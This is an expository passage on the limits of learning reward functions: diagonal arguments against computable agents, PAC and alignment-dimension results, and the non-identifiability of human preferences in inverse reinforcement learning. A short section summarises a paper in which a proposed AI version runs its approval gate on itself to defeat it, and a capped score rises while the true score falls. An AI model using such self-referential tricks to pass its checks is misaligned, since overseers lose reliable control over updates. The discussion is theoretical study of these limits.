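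Similar results hold when rewards are random and the agent has to forecast their probabilities. The forecasts given by the rule (a + 1)/(n + 2), where a is the number of times action 1 was rewarded in n situations, converge to the true probability for a coin of any bias. These coins form an uncountable family of reward sources, but Belot proves that the sources any given forecaster learns form a meagre set, even if learning allows inaccurate forecasts in a vanishing share of situations. For a computable forecaster facing computable sources, the set is effectively meagre.

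### Success by the agent's own prior

By contrast, a Bayesian agent may assign probability zero to failing to learn the true reward function. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions, and updates it with each observation. Suppose the prior gives some reward function r a weight c greater than zero. The probability of the first n entries of r falls as n grows, but never below c, so the ratio of each probability to the one before it tends to 1. That ratio is the probability the agent gives to the next rewarded action, so the agent learns r. If the weights of countably many reward functions add up to 1, the agent's prior gives probability 1 to learning the true one.

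But if a program computes the prior, we can build a computable reward function that always rewards the action the agent considers less probable, handling near-ties as we do for agents that toss coins. The agent doesn't learn this reward function, so the prior must give that function weight zero. Therefore, no computable prior gives positive weight to every computable reward function.

An uncomputable prior can do so, and it then also gives weight to the diagonal reward function of each computable agent. By this prior, every total computable agent has a positive probability of failing. That probability can be very small. Since the weights add up to 1, finitely many reward functions carry 99.9999% of the total, and some computable agent learns all of them. Under such a distribution, the reward functions that a well-chosen agent learns have a measure close to one, though never equal to one.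 (Choosing the agent requires programs for those reward functions, which nobody may have.)

### The charge of overconfidence

An agent's certainty that it will succeed seems harder to justify when the agent knows that it could fail. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that Bayesian theory makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". His target is a family of theorems showing that a Bayesian agent assigns probability one to its beliefs eventually converging to the truth.

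His argument concerns questions that no finite amount of evidence can settle, such as whether the rewards will be 0 forever from some point on. Suppose an agent gives half its prior to fair coin tosses and spreads the other half over a list of the reward functions that end in 0s forever. The first function, 0, 0, 0, …, gets nine tenths of that half, the second gets nine hundredths, and so on. After five 0s, the agent is more than 96% confident that the rewards will end in 0s. If each of the next three rewards then contradicts the most probable function remaining on the list, the agent's confidence drops to 21% or less.

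An adversary can repeat this forever. A run of rewards that matches a function on the list raises the agent's confidence again, and a few contradictions lower it, so the agent never settles on an answer. Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, after any observations, some continuation would raise its probability for "yes" to at least ½ and another would lower it below ½. He proves that for every open-minded prior, the sequences that move this probability back and forth across ½ forever are comeagre, or typical in the topological sense. The prior nevertheless gives them probability zero. Any method for answering the question has such failures, but only a Bayesian agent has to be certain that they won't occur.

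Belot anticipates the reply that these sequences are mere sceptical scenarios, like the possibility that all one's experience is a dream. He answers that in this problem, unlike in a sceptical scenario, the evidence eventually refutes every false hypothesis about the sequence. He also does not think that rationality could forbid open-minded priors. Someone observing a possibly chaotic physical system may reasonably refuse to decide from any finite record whether it is periodic.

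Zaffora Blando (2024) reports in *Pride and Probability* that Adam Elga in 2016, and later Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, suggested changing the theory by dropping countable additivity. This rule makes the probability of a countable union of disjoint events equal to the sum of their probabilities. Without it, an agent could give probability ½ to "1s forever" and ½ to "1s until some situation, then 0s", while giving each possible switching point probability zero. However many 1s it saw, the agent would keep both probabilities at ½. It would therefore give probability ½ to a sequence on which it never reaches the truth, and could admit that it might fail.

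Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument against agents with exact probabilities but denies that it extends neatly to agents with imprecise ones. He takes this as a reason to prefer imprecise probabilities. According to Zaffora Blando, Simon Huttegger would use a formalism that ignores distinctions that only infinitely many observations could reveal.

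Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reject the topological standard itself, because meeting it would require extreme prior beliefs about long-run frequencies. In the Banach–Mazur game, Player 2 can push the share of 1s above 99% and back below 1% at every turn, so in a typical sequence the frequency never settles. An agent that gave typical sequences most of its probability would have to be nearly sure, before seeing any evidence, that the frequency would never settle. Cisewski and colleagues propose that an agent is modest if new facts can resolve its disagreements with others.

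This is a good reason not to treat "typical" as "probable", but part of the problem remains, since Belot also proves that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences. Whether failure is typical depends on the question. Zaffora Blando finds several classes of questions, all close to continuous in the mathematical sense, for which convergence to the truth is typical, and shows that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it is not.

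For computable agents, the objection can be made without topology. A Bayesian agent with a computable prior could compute, entry by entry, a reward function that it will never learn, yet it must give that function probability zero. Dropping countable additivity doesn't avoid this, because the proof that an agent learns any reward function to which it gives positive probability doesn't use countable additivity.

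### What computable Bayesian agents can learn

In his later work, Belot asks how much a computable Bayesian agent can learn and how confident it can become. The agent confidently learns a reward function if the probability it assigns to the next rewarded action tends to 1. He proves that some computable prior confidently learns every member of a set exactly when some total agent strictly learns them all. By Bārzdiņš's theorem, any such set lies inside a uniformly computable list.

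Turning the prior into a total agent is the difficult step, because comparing a probability with ½ may never finish. So Belot looks for a threshold that the prior never hits. He lists all finite observations and constructs a number between, say, 0.6 and 0.7, choosing each later decimal digit to differ by two from the corresponding digit of one of the prior's probabilities. Comparing a probability with this number always takes finitely many steps. If the probability for the rewarded action tends to 1, the new threshold eventually gives the right estimates too.

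Even if we let the agent's probabilities fail to approach 1 on a set of situations that makes up less than half of the total, the reward functions it learns still form an effectively meagre set.

An agent can learn more reward functions if it only has to give the rewarded action any probability above ½. Some computable prior learns every self-describing reward function in this sense, by imitating the partial agent that learns them. But Belot proves that no such prior can give probability one to the set of computable reward functions. If it did, it would spread all its weight over countably many reward functions and learn each of them. These would form a dense set, since a prior in Belot's sense gives every finite list of observations a positive probability. The set of reward functions the agent learns would then be effectively meagre, so it could not include all the self-describing ones,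 which do not form an effectively meagre set.

A computable Bayesian agent that knows its rewards come from a program must therefore either build this knowledge into its prior and miss some self-describing reward functions, or learn them all with a prior that gives weight to uncomputable rewards. One could blame the agent for ignoring what it knows, or doubt that it must use everything it knows. In *That Does Not Compute*, Belot takes the second view of a similar conflict over the rule that an agent's beliefs should match the objective chances. He counts it against a theory of chance if no computable agent could follow the rule under that theory.

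## How complex and costly the contradicting reward function is

Every total computable agent has a diagonal reward function, but that function might be so complicated, or so slow to compute, that no agent would ever encounter it. How complicated and slow it has to be depends on the agent. A weak agent can fail on a very simple reward function, while a capable one fails at every step only on reward functions whose programs are long, slow or both.

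### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a reward function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has very low complexity. A sequence that begins with the results of a million coin tosses and continues with 0s almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because its program has to contain the results in some form. The figure depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts it by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The complexity of an agent is the length of the shortest program that gives the same estimates as the agent.

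The diagonal reward function b of an agent A is hardly more complex than A, as Legg points out. A program for b needs only the shortest program for A and a short loop that runs it, flips its estimate and adds the result to the list of observations. The loop is the same for every agent. Writing K for complexity and c for the length of the loop, we get

K(b) ≤ K(A) + c.

This is only an upper limit, and b can be far simpler than A. Suppose an agent estimates 0 as long as action 1 has produced the reward every time, but runs a trillion-bit program once action 0 has produced it. The agent's diagonal reward function b is 1, 1, 1, …, so the large program never runs.

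High complexity doesn't make a reward function hard to learn, either. An agent that always estimates 0 stops making mistakes on the coin-toss sequence after the million tosses. If the same million results repeat forever, an agent can learn them by assuming the shortest cycle that fits its observations. Legg uses both kinds of example to show that one very simple agent can learn reward functions of unlimited complexity.

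### Why a powerful agent needs a long program

But a simple agent cannot learn all reward functions up to a high complexity. Suppose A strictly learns every reward function with a complexity of at most n. It doesn't learn b, so K(b) must be greater than n. Since K(b) is at most K(A) + c, it follows that K(A) > n − c. For example, an agent needs a program of about a megabyte to learn every reward function with a complexity of up to eight million bits.

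Legg proves this bound for strict learning. Because A is wrong about b in every situation, the bound also holds for total agents that learn on average. It does not hold for partial agents, since Podnieks's agent has a short program and learns every computable reward function on average.

The bound is nearly exact. Legg shows that some agent with a complexity of about n + 2 log₂ n strictly learns every reward function of complexity up to n. This agent has a built-in number h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print an infinite sequence. To estimate the reward in situation k, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k entries. It then takes its estimate from the first of these, in alphabetical order, that agrees with its observations. The wait always ends, because h programs print forever. When k is small, the first h programs to print k entries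 may include some that later stop printing. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that print forever reach entry k, and the true reward function's program is among them.

Nearly all of the agent's length comes from h, which can have up to 302 digits when n is 1,000. No program can calculate h for every n. If one could, a designer could merge the agents for all n into one total agent that learns every computable reward function, which is impossible. The proof therefore shows that the agent exists without showing how to write it. If a designer guessed h too high, the agent would at some point wait forever, while with too low a guess it would always answer but might permanently leave out a reward function whose program is slow.

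Although no computable reward function defeats every computable agent, a single one can defeat all total agents below a given length. To construct it, Legg describes an agent that considers all total agents with programs shorter than n bits and copies the estimate of whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. It again uses a built-in count to determine when it has found them all. On this agent's diagonal reward function, the short agent with the fewest mistakes is always wrong. Its mistakes add up until another short agent has the fewest, and then that agent is wrong, so all of them make infinitely many mistakes. If there are N short agents, each is wrong in at least about one situation in N, so none of them learns the reward function even on average. If n is one million, a reward function only slightly more complex than a million bits defeats every total agent whose program is shorter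 than 125 kilobytes.

### What mathematicians can prove about powerful agents

When n is large, nobody could prove that an agent learns every reward function of complexity up to n, even if it does. Legg imagines a program that goes through all proofs in some formal system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, until it finds a proof that a particular agent has this ability, and then outputs that agent. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so any agent it outputs has a complexity of at most about log₂ n plus a constant. But an agent with this ability has a complexity of more than n − c, which is greater than that limit when n is large. The search therefore never finds a proof.

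Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, proofs are no longer possible when n is on the order of 1,000. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of text.

His theorem covers any consistent system that can express such statements, which is slightly too broad. A very weak system could have an axiom saying that the majority agent learns everything of complexity up to n, and still be consistent. The argument works if the system proves only true statements of this kind, or if it is consistent and strong enough to carry out the argument itself.

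Legg concludes that nobody can discover extremely powerful reinforcement learning algorithms mathematically. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because it only rules out proofs of one particular guarantee. A designer could have the right value of h without being able to prove it. Mathematicians can also prove strong guarantees for other large sets of reward functions, including all those computable within a given time.

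### How long the rewards take to compute

Computing the next diagonal reward takes one run of the agent if the earlier rewards are stored. Otherwise, a program has to recompute them from the beginning, so the n-th reward takes n runs. If the agent takes k steps in situation k, the thousandth reward takes about 1,000 steps with the earlier rewards and 500,500 without them. If the agent takes 2^k steps, starting from the beginning only doubles the time, because the last run takes about as long as all the earlier ones together. An environment that runs alongside the agent can store the past rewards, so it needs about as much computing time as the agent.

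A slow enough agent can therefore learn every reward function that can be computed within a given time limit. Take any computable time limit f, such as f(n) = 2^n, and consider the reward functions for which some program prints the first n entries within f(n) steps for all sufficiently large n. Legg describes an agent that strictly learns all of these. After n observations, it runs every program of at most n bits for f(n + 1) steps. It then follows the first program, in order, that has reproduced the observations and printed one more entry. The agent always answers because each run has a step limit. From some situation onwards, the true program always finishes within that limit, and each program ahead of it can then cause at most one more mistake.

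This agent has a short program because it only needs a description of f. The reward functions that require a long program are the ones that take extremely long to compute.

The agent's program is short but slow. With the limit 2^n, after 30 observations it runs about two billion programs for about two billion steps each. The agent could not be much faster than its limit f(n). If its first n estimates always took slightly fewer than f(n) steps in total, its diagonal reward function could be computed within the limit, and the agent would have to learn a function on which it is always wrong, which is impossible. The diagonal reward function of the agent for 2^n can be computed within the limit 8^n, so the corresponding agent for 8^n learns it. That agent needs around 16^n steps per estimate, and its own diagonal reward function takes longer to compute.

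Some total agent strictly learns every reward function in a set if and only if one computable time limit covers the whole set. Zeugmann and Zilles credit this theorem to Bārzdiņš and Freivalds. Belot traces the link between time limits and uniformly computable lists to Blum and Blum's *Toward a Mathematical Theory of Inductive Inference* (1975).

A uniformly computable list of reward functions gives a computable time limit t, where t(n) is the longest time the list's program takes to compute the reward in situation n for any of the first n functions. The k-th function then stays within t from situation k onwards. Conversely, a computable time limit gives a list, made by running every program with that limit and entering a 0 wherever the program takes too long. The list includes a version of each program for every possible extra time allowance in the early situations, because a program may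 be slow at first. No uniformly computable list contains every computable reward function, so no computable time limit covers them all.

According to Freivalds and colleagues, an agent that makes close to the minimum number of mistakes, about log₂ k on the k-th reward function of a list, may need computing time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of observations.

Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, compares the limit 2^n with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations. 2^n exceeds that number when n is above 400. Hibbard concludes that the agent for this limit can learn any sequence that our universe can generate, but would be far too slow to run there. However, a universe that performs finitely many operations generates only finite sequences, and every agent makes only finitely many mistakes on those.

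### Finite horizons and capped resources

If there are only N situations, we have to count an agent's mistakes instead of asking whether they ever end. The diagonal construction still gives a table of N rewards on which a deterministic agent is always wrong. Computability no longer matters, because a program can contain any finite table.

A deterministic agent is wrong every time on exactly one reward table. Each pattern of right and wrong estimates corresponds to a single table, because the agent's estimate and the pattern together determine each reward in turn. For 20 situations, there are 1,048,576 tables, and any deterministic agent is right every time on one of them and wrong exactly ten times on 184,756. A sophisticated agent can do better than a crude one only if some tables are more likely than others.

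A reward function for a finite horizon doesn't have to include the agent's program. A table of 1,000 rewards takes about 1,000 bits, even if the program takes a trillion. Finding the right table requires a thousand runs of the agent or extraordinary luck, but using it doesn't require running the agent.

A cap on computing time can block the construction. If a program must produce each reward within T steps and the agent takes more than T steps to make an estimate, the program can't compute the rewards by running the agent.

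The same thing happens in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026), where an automated gate has to accept or reject proposed new versions of an AI system. In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. No computable gate that always answers can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Like the system that defeats Melo and colleagues' alignment verifier, a proposed version could run the gate on itself and be an improvement only if the gate rejects it. A search procedure also fails, even if it only has to find one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains any, because the list can include a proposal that contradicts the search.

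Moser and colleagues show that limits restore the guarantees. If the gate tests a fixed number of proposals for at most T steps each, and counts only what a program achieves in that time, it finds an improvement whenever there is one among those proposals. A proposal that ran this gate inside itself could not finish in time, because the gate takes more than T steps. The limits may vary with the proposals as long as they remain computable, much as a learning agent can handle any computable time limit.

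The capped score can still rise while the true score falls. In one construction with ten tasks, the original program solves all ten, but too slowly for the capped score to count them. Each new version solves one more task quickly enough to count and fails one more completely. After five accepted updates, the capped score has risen from 0 to 5, while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5.

A gate judges complete programs, as the alignment verifier does, whereas the agent learns a reward function from past rewards. The gate can avoid every false approval by rejecting everything, but the agent has no such safe answer. Time limits help the agent more, because an agent for the limit f learns the true rewards of every function within that limit, while a gate with a time limit measures only a substitute for the true score.

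### What the reward function has to contain

If a reward function contradicts an agent at every step, flipping each reward gives the agent's estimate. Any program for the reward function, with a flip added, therefore computes all of the agent's estimates on that history. The program doesn't have to resemble the agent's code. For example, a program can defeat the majority agent just by alternating between the two rewards.

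No such shortcut exists against a capable agent. If the agent learns every reward function of complexity up to n, the contradicting reward function's program must be longer than n bits. The agent with the built-in number h is only slightly longer than n bits, so a reward function that always contradicts it must contain nearly as much information as the agent. If an agent learns every reward function computable within a time limit, the program's running time must exceed that limit infinitely often. In effect, the reward function has to include a working copy of the agent, or something that gives the same estimates on that one history.

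An environment that sees the agent's estimates can find a program that reproduces them. Hibbard studies a game in which an opponent sees all of the agent's earlier estimates and tries to contradict the next one. For any computable time limit, he constructs an opponent that, against any agent running within that limit, contradicts every estimate from some round on. The opponent runs more and more programs and uses the first one that reproduces the agent's past estimates to predict the next. Its program is short and contains no copy of the agent, but it needs much more computing time than the agents it defeats. An agent with a similar advantage in computing time can learn to predict its opponents in the same way, so Hibbard describes the game as an arms race in computing resources.

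## Restricted sets of reward functions that can be learned

An agent doesn't need more computing time than its opponents if its designer can rule out most reward functions in advance. The agent's diagonal reward function still exists, but it can't be among the remaining candidates if the agent learns all of them.

### Voting among finitely many candidates

Suppose a designer has programs for N reward functions and knows that one of them is correct. The agent can then use the weighted vote with equal weights. Each mistake lets it drop at least half of the remaining candidates, so it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 19 for a million candidates.

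No agent can guarantee fewer than 19 mistakes on every set of a million candidate reward functions. Such a set can include all 524,288 patterns of rewards in the first 19 situations, and the agent is wrong all 19 times under one of those patterns.

With more than two actions, the vote needs full feedback to work this well. Suppose there are ten actions, exactly one gives a reward, and the agent has only partial feedback. After a mistake, it can drop only the candidates that voted for the action it chose, which may be only a tenth of the total. For a million candidates, the limit rises from 19 mistakes to 131.

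If the true reward function is not among the candidates, the agent may drop them all. An agent with a million candidates has none left after at most 20 mistakes on its own diagonal reward function. The agent drops a candidate after one wrong prediction, even if that candidate is right 99% of the time.

A common remedy is to halve a candidate's weight after each mistake instead of dropping it. Whenever the agent is wrong, candidates that were also wrong held at least half of the total weight, so halving their weights reduces the total to three quarters or less. If the best candidate makes m mistakes, its weight is still 1/2^m. The agent therefore makes at most (m + log₂ N)/log₂(4/3) mistakes, or about 2.4 times (m + log₂ N). If the best of a million candidates makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 situations, the agent makes at most 288. If the best candidate is wrong half the time, the bound is larger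 than the number of situations and guarantees nothing. Exponential weighting gives a much better guarantee in such cases.

### Learning from random examples

In many applications, an agent trains on random examples and then faces new ones from the same source. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, defines successful learning in this case. The designer chooses an error rate ε and a failure probability δ. A set of functions is PAC-learnable if some number of examples, fixed in advance, lets a learner reach an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must be enough whichever function in the set is the true one and whatever distribution the examples come from.

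Every finite set meets this standard. The learner can choose any candidate that fits all m examples. A candidate with an error rate above ε fits them all with probability less than e^(−εm), so the probability that any such candidate among the N in the set fits them all is less than N·e^(−εm). This bound is at most δ once m reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. With a million candidates and both ε and δ at 1%, 1,843 examples are enough.

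Whether an infinite set of functions can be learned depends on how freely its functions can vary. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set is the largest number of points on which its functions produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, the set of functions that are 1 above some cutoff temperature and 0 below it has a VC dimension of 1, because its functions can give a single temperature either value but can never give 1 to a lower temperature and 0 to a higher one. For predicting a 0 or a 1, a set is PAC-learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

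### Choosing a good response

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) applies this standard to language models. Its reward functions score each response to a prompt 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. An existing model, the reference policy, writes the responses. It may be unreliable, but each response must have at least a fixed probability γ of being good. The learner trains on m random prompts with k responses each and sees which responses are good. It then receives k responses to a new prompt and has to pick a good one. A set of reward functions is "alignment learnable" if, for any γ, ε and δ, some finite k and m are enough whichever reward function in the set is the true one.

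Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension of a set of reward functions using triples, each consisting of a prompt and two responses to it. The set shatters a group of triples if, for every way of choosing one response from each triple, some function in the set gives 1 to all the chosen responses and 0 to all the others. The alignment dimension is the largest number of triples that the set shatters, or infinity if there is no largest number. The theorem is that a set is alignment learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite.

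For example, suppose a user asks two questions and may want either a short or a long answer to each. A set with one reward function for each of the four combinations shatters the two triples together, so its dimension is 2. If the designer finds out that nobody wants two long answers and removes the function for that combination, the set no longer shatters the two triples together, but it still shatters each one separately, so its dimension is 1.

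The alignment dimension can be much smaller than the VC dimension, because a learner can often pick a good response without knowing the whole reward function. Hanneke and colleagues give an example with infinitely many prompts and two responses to each. Response A is always good, while response B is good for some prompts and bad for others, in any pattern. The VC dimension is infinite, but the alignment dimension is 0. Without any training, the learner can pick A whenever A is among the candidates and otherwise pick B, which must be good if any candidate is. A learner that first fitted a reward function to training examples could do worse, because it might wrongly rate B as good on new prompts and choose it.

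The proof that a finite alignment dimension is enough uses a tournament. From the training data, the learner builds a comparator that picks the good response from a pair with one good and one bad. The VC dimension of this comparison task equals the alignment dimension, so a finite number of examples can make the comparator as accurate as needed. The learner then compares every pair of candidates sampled from the reference policy and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose B of the candidates are bad, at least one is good, and the comparator makes no mistakes on mixed pairs. Each good candidate beats all B bad ones, while a bad candidate can beat at most the other B − 1, so the winner is good. If half of the reference policy's responses are good and the learner may fail on 1% of prompts, 11 candidates are enough, provided the comparator errs on no more than about one pair in 11,000.

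For the converse, suppose a set of reward functions shatters at least 4mk² triples. Suppose also that prompts are drawn at random from these triples, the reference policy produces each of the two responses half the time, and a coin toss for each triple decides which response is good. The training data cover at most mk triples. With probability at least ¾, all the candidates in the test come from other triples, and the learner can only guess. Its average error is therefore at least ⅜, so its error is at least ⅜ for some reward function in the set. A set of infinite dimension shatters enough triples for this argument to hold for every m and k.

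The theorem assumes that the true reward function belongs to the set, but there may be no true reward function when the data come from several people. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that no numerical reward can match a cycle like this, because the three differences in reward must add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive.

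### All computable reward functions at once

The set of all computable reward functions on an infinite domain has infinite alignment dimension. For any d prompts with two responses each, and any choice of one response from each pair, the reward function that gives 1 to the chosen responses and 0 to everything else is computable, because a program can store the d choices in a table. The set therefore shatters every such collection of triples, however large. The same holds in the basic setting if we treat situations as prompts and the two actions as responses.

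This obstacle is statistical, so more computing power doesn't remove it. The lower bound applies to any learner, including one with a halting oracle, although such an agent strictly learns every computable reward function in the basic setting. PAC learning requires a single number of examples, fixed beforehand, that works for every candidate reward function. Strict learning lets the number of mistakes depend on the true reward function, so the agent may make a thousand mistakes on one and a trillion on another.

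Even the set of reward functions that are 0 from some point on has infinite dimension, because the argument uses only finite tables. The simple majority agent strictly learns every function in this set.

Limits on running time and on program length therefore help in different ways. With a computable time limit such as 2^n, one computable agent can strictly learn every reward function within the limit. However, the set's dimension is still infinite because it contains all the finite tables. With a limit of n bits on program length, the dimension is at most n, because shattering d triples takes 2^d different functions and there are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs. But the designer can't in general tell which of those programs halt on every input, as with Legg's agent for such a set.

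A finite dimension doesn't guarantee that a program can learn the set either. The set whose only member is the reward function based on the halting problem has dimension 0, since there is nothing to find out, but no program can choose the right response to every prompt.

A finite domain always gives a finite alignment dimension, but the dimension can be too large for this to help much in practice. For example, there are about 2 × 10^28 strings of twenty letters. If each string is a prompt with two possible responses and any pattern of rewards is possible, the alignment dimension is also about 2 × 10^28.

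### A known objective in an unknown environment

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an agent can learn every computable objective in the second of the two tasks called learning, where it already has the objective and has to learn how the environment works. This is compatible with the result that no computable agent can learn every computable reward function, because that result is about learning the reward function itself.

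The objective gives a score to every infinite path of states and actions. It is computable if a program can read the path and print better and better approximations to the score. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent sees which state it is in but doesn't know the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The agent can return to the starting state at any time while it collects data. It must then produce a policy that is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The amount of computation may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities.

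The proof uses the fact that a program can read only a finite part of a path before it prints a number. Since there are finitely many states and actions, one horizon H is long enough for the required accuracy on all paths, and a program can find it. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the score. The agent can ignore what happens after step H, treat each history up to that step as a separate state, and use a known PAC algorithm for problems of fixed length. This may be too slow to be practical. With ten states, four actions and a horizon of 20, there are about 10^32 histories of full length.

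The diagonal argument does not apply here, because the algorithm receives the objective's program. If the objective is the majority agent's diagonal reward function, the algorithm can tell from the program that action 1 is rewarded in odd-numbered situations.

A deterministic environment with finitely many states can produce only sequences that eventually repeat, and the agent may use more data when there are more states. The diagonal sequence therefore can't, in general, be hidden in the environment instead, for example by giving the agent the known goal of turning a light green and letting the sequence determine which button works.

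Yang's later thesis, *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (2025), studies goals without a deadline, such as "eventually reach the flag". No finite part of a path can show that the agent will never reach the flag, so this objective is not computable. Yang proves that it is not PAC-learnable either. Suppose one action leads to the flag with probability p at each attempt, another leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent typically needs about 1/p attempts to see any difference, and p may be arbitrarily small. When Yang ran existing algorithms on such an environment, the amount of data they needed increased steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

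Adding a deadline, such as 15 steps, makes the goal learnable. For goals without a deadline, Yang proposes learning a good policy for each of a series of longer and longer deadlines. If the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, its choice eventually becomes nearly optimal for the original goal. But as with limit-computable functions, nobody can tell when this has happened.

These guarantees apply only to the objective as written. In one of Yang's examples, a designer wants a robot to reach a flag without stepping in water, so the designer gives it a reward for the flag and a penalty for water. If the penalty is too small, the robot takes a shortcut through the water, and if it is too large, the robot never moves.

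### Behaviour that fits every reward function

A designer who can't write down the objective may try to infer it from what people do. This can fail even with unlimited data, for a reason unrelated to computability.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R). For example, someone who orders coffee every morning although tea is available may want coffee and choose well, want tea and always choose the worse option, or have no preference and act from habit.

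Any policy π is compatible with any reward function R, because there is a planner p that returns π for every input, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result of Everitt and colleagues about agents that know nothing about the true reward. Whatever policy such an agent follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help to separate planners from rewards. The same preference does help in prediction, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. If all data sequences are equally likely, no method of prediction is better than any other, but a preference for simple hypotheses makes learning possible.

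Measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by the length of its shortest program. Any pair that explains the policy can be turned into a program for the policy by applying p to R, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Several absurd pairs are almost exactly that short:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward function that is 0 everywhere;
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward function that pays 1 for whatever π does;
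- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with a reward function that pays −1 for whatever π does.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic pair is longer because it has to specify human biases in detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what they will pay for wine less. Whether it is longer also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic pair has the shortest program.

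Another of the paper's results doesn't need the conjecture. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before planning, the new pair of planner and reward function predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple, but it implies that the person wants the opposite. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't rule out the absurd explanations either.

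Neither more observations nor a halting oracle would help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every state. In the basic setting, every wrong reward function that matters eventually makes a wrong prediction, so the agent can drop it, but the wrong explanations here predict the person's behavior correctly in every state.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

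Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational. The usual one in inverse reinforcement learning is that people choose better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. Under this assumption, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour determines the reward function up to a change called shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), and replace the reward r(s, a) by

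r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β·E[Φ(s′)],

where β is the factor by which each later step counts less and E[Φ(s′)] is the expected number of the next state. Over a whole path, each amount the formula subtracts cancels the one it adds at the next step, on average. Only the number of the starting state remains, which no action can change, so behaviour stays the same.

Shaping is harmless while the agent stays in the same environment. In a different environment, the same actions lead to different states, so the amounts no longer cancel and the agent may pursue something the person never wanted. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys ways to avoid this problem. An observer who sees a rational person act in two sufficiently different environments, or sees experts who plan different distances ahead, can determine the reward function except for harmless changes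 such as adding a constant. The paper also describes a model with 360 million parameters that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

These results don't prove that the assumed planner is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that its model can find a reward function for any policy that takes every action with positive probability. If people don't choose the way the model assumes, that reward function may not match what they want.

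*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. A biased user recognizes a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, an option that succeeds half the time appears to succeed 60% of the time. The user therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option does succeed 60% of the time, and an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user it is.

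Intervening can help an observer detect confirmation bias, where users discount an option's failures more heavily the surer they are of it. The observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, while a sufficiently confident biased user keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures are enough for any required accuracy. The test may not detect a bias that does not depend on the user's beliefs, and it is not yet known whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

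The test works because the observer only has to distinguish two kinds of user. Interventions don't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result in general, because their observer already knows how the person would react to every intervention.

Looking inside a person might reveal her reward function when her behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want to win his money, or to lose to him because she hopes to seduce him. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. If her decision comes from a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is above one half, she seems to want the money. If the program judges Bob's hand from his confident manner and stays in when her chance is below one half, she seems to want to lose. But an observer must know what the program's variables stand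 for to interpret it this way, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

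## What the argument shows about learning human values

The diagonal theorem is about an agent that must learn every reward function in an unlimited set, through an endless series of new situations, even if the rewards contradict each of its estimates. An AI system that tries to learn what people want may face only some of these conditions.

### Which of the theorem's conditions value learning meets

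The theorem depends on there being infinitely many candidate reward functions, because for any finite set, some agent can learn every function in it. There are probably only finitely many candidates for human values. A brain is finite, so a complete description of a person's values should fit into some number of bits, n. That leaves at most 2^n candidates, and a weighted vote among them makes at most n mistakes. People also reach their judgments within a lifetime, so a single time limit covers all the candidates. For any computable time limit, a slow enough agent can learn every reward function that can be computed within it.

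These limits may be far too large to help. If the description takes a gigabyte, the vote could make eight billion mistakes. In that case, the obstacle is the number of candidates, not computability.

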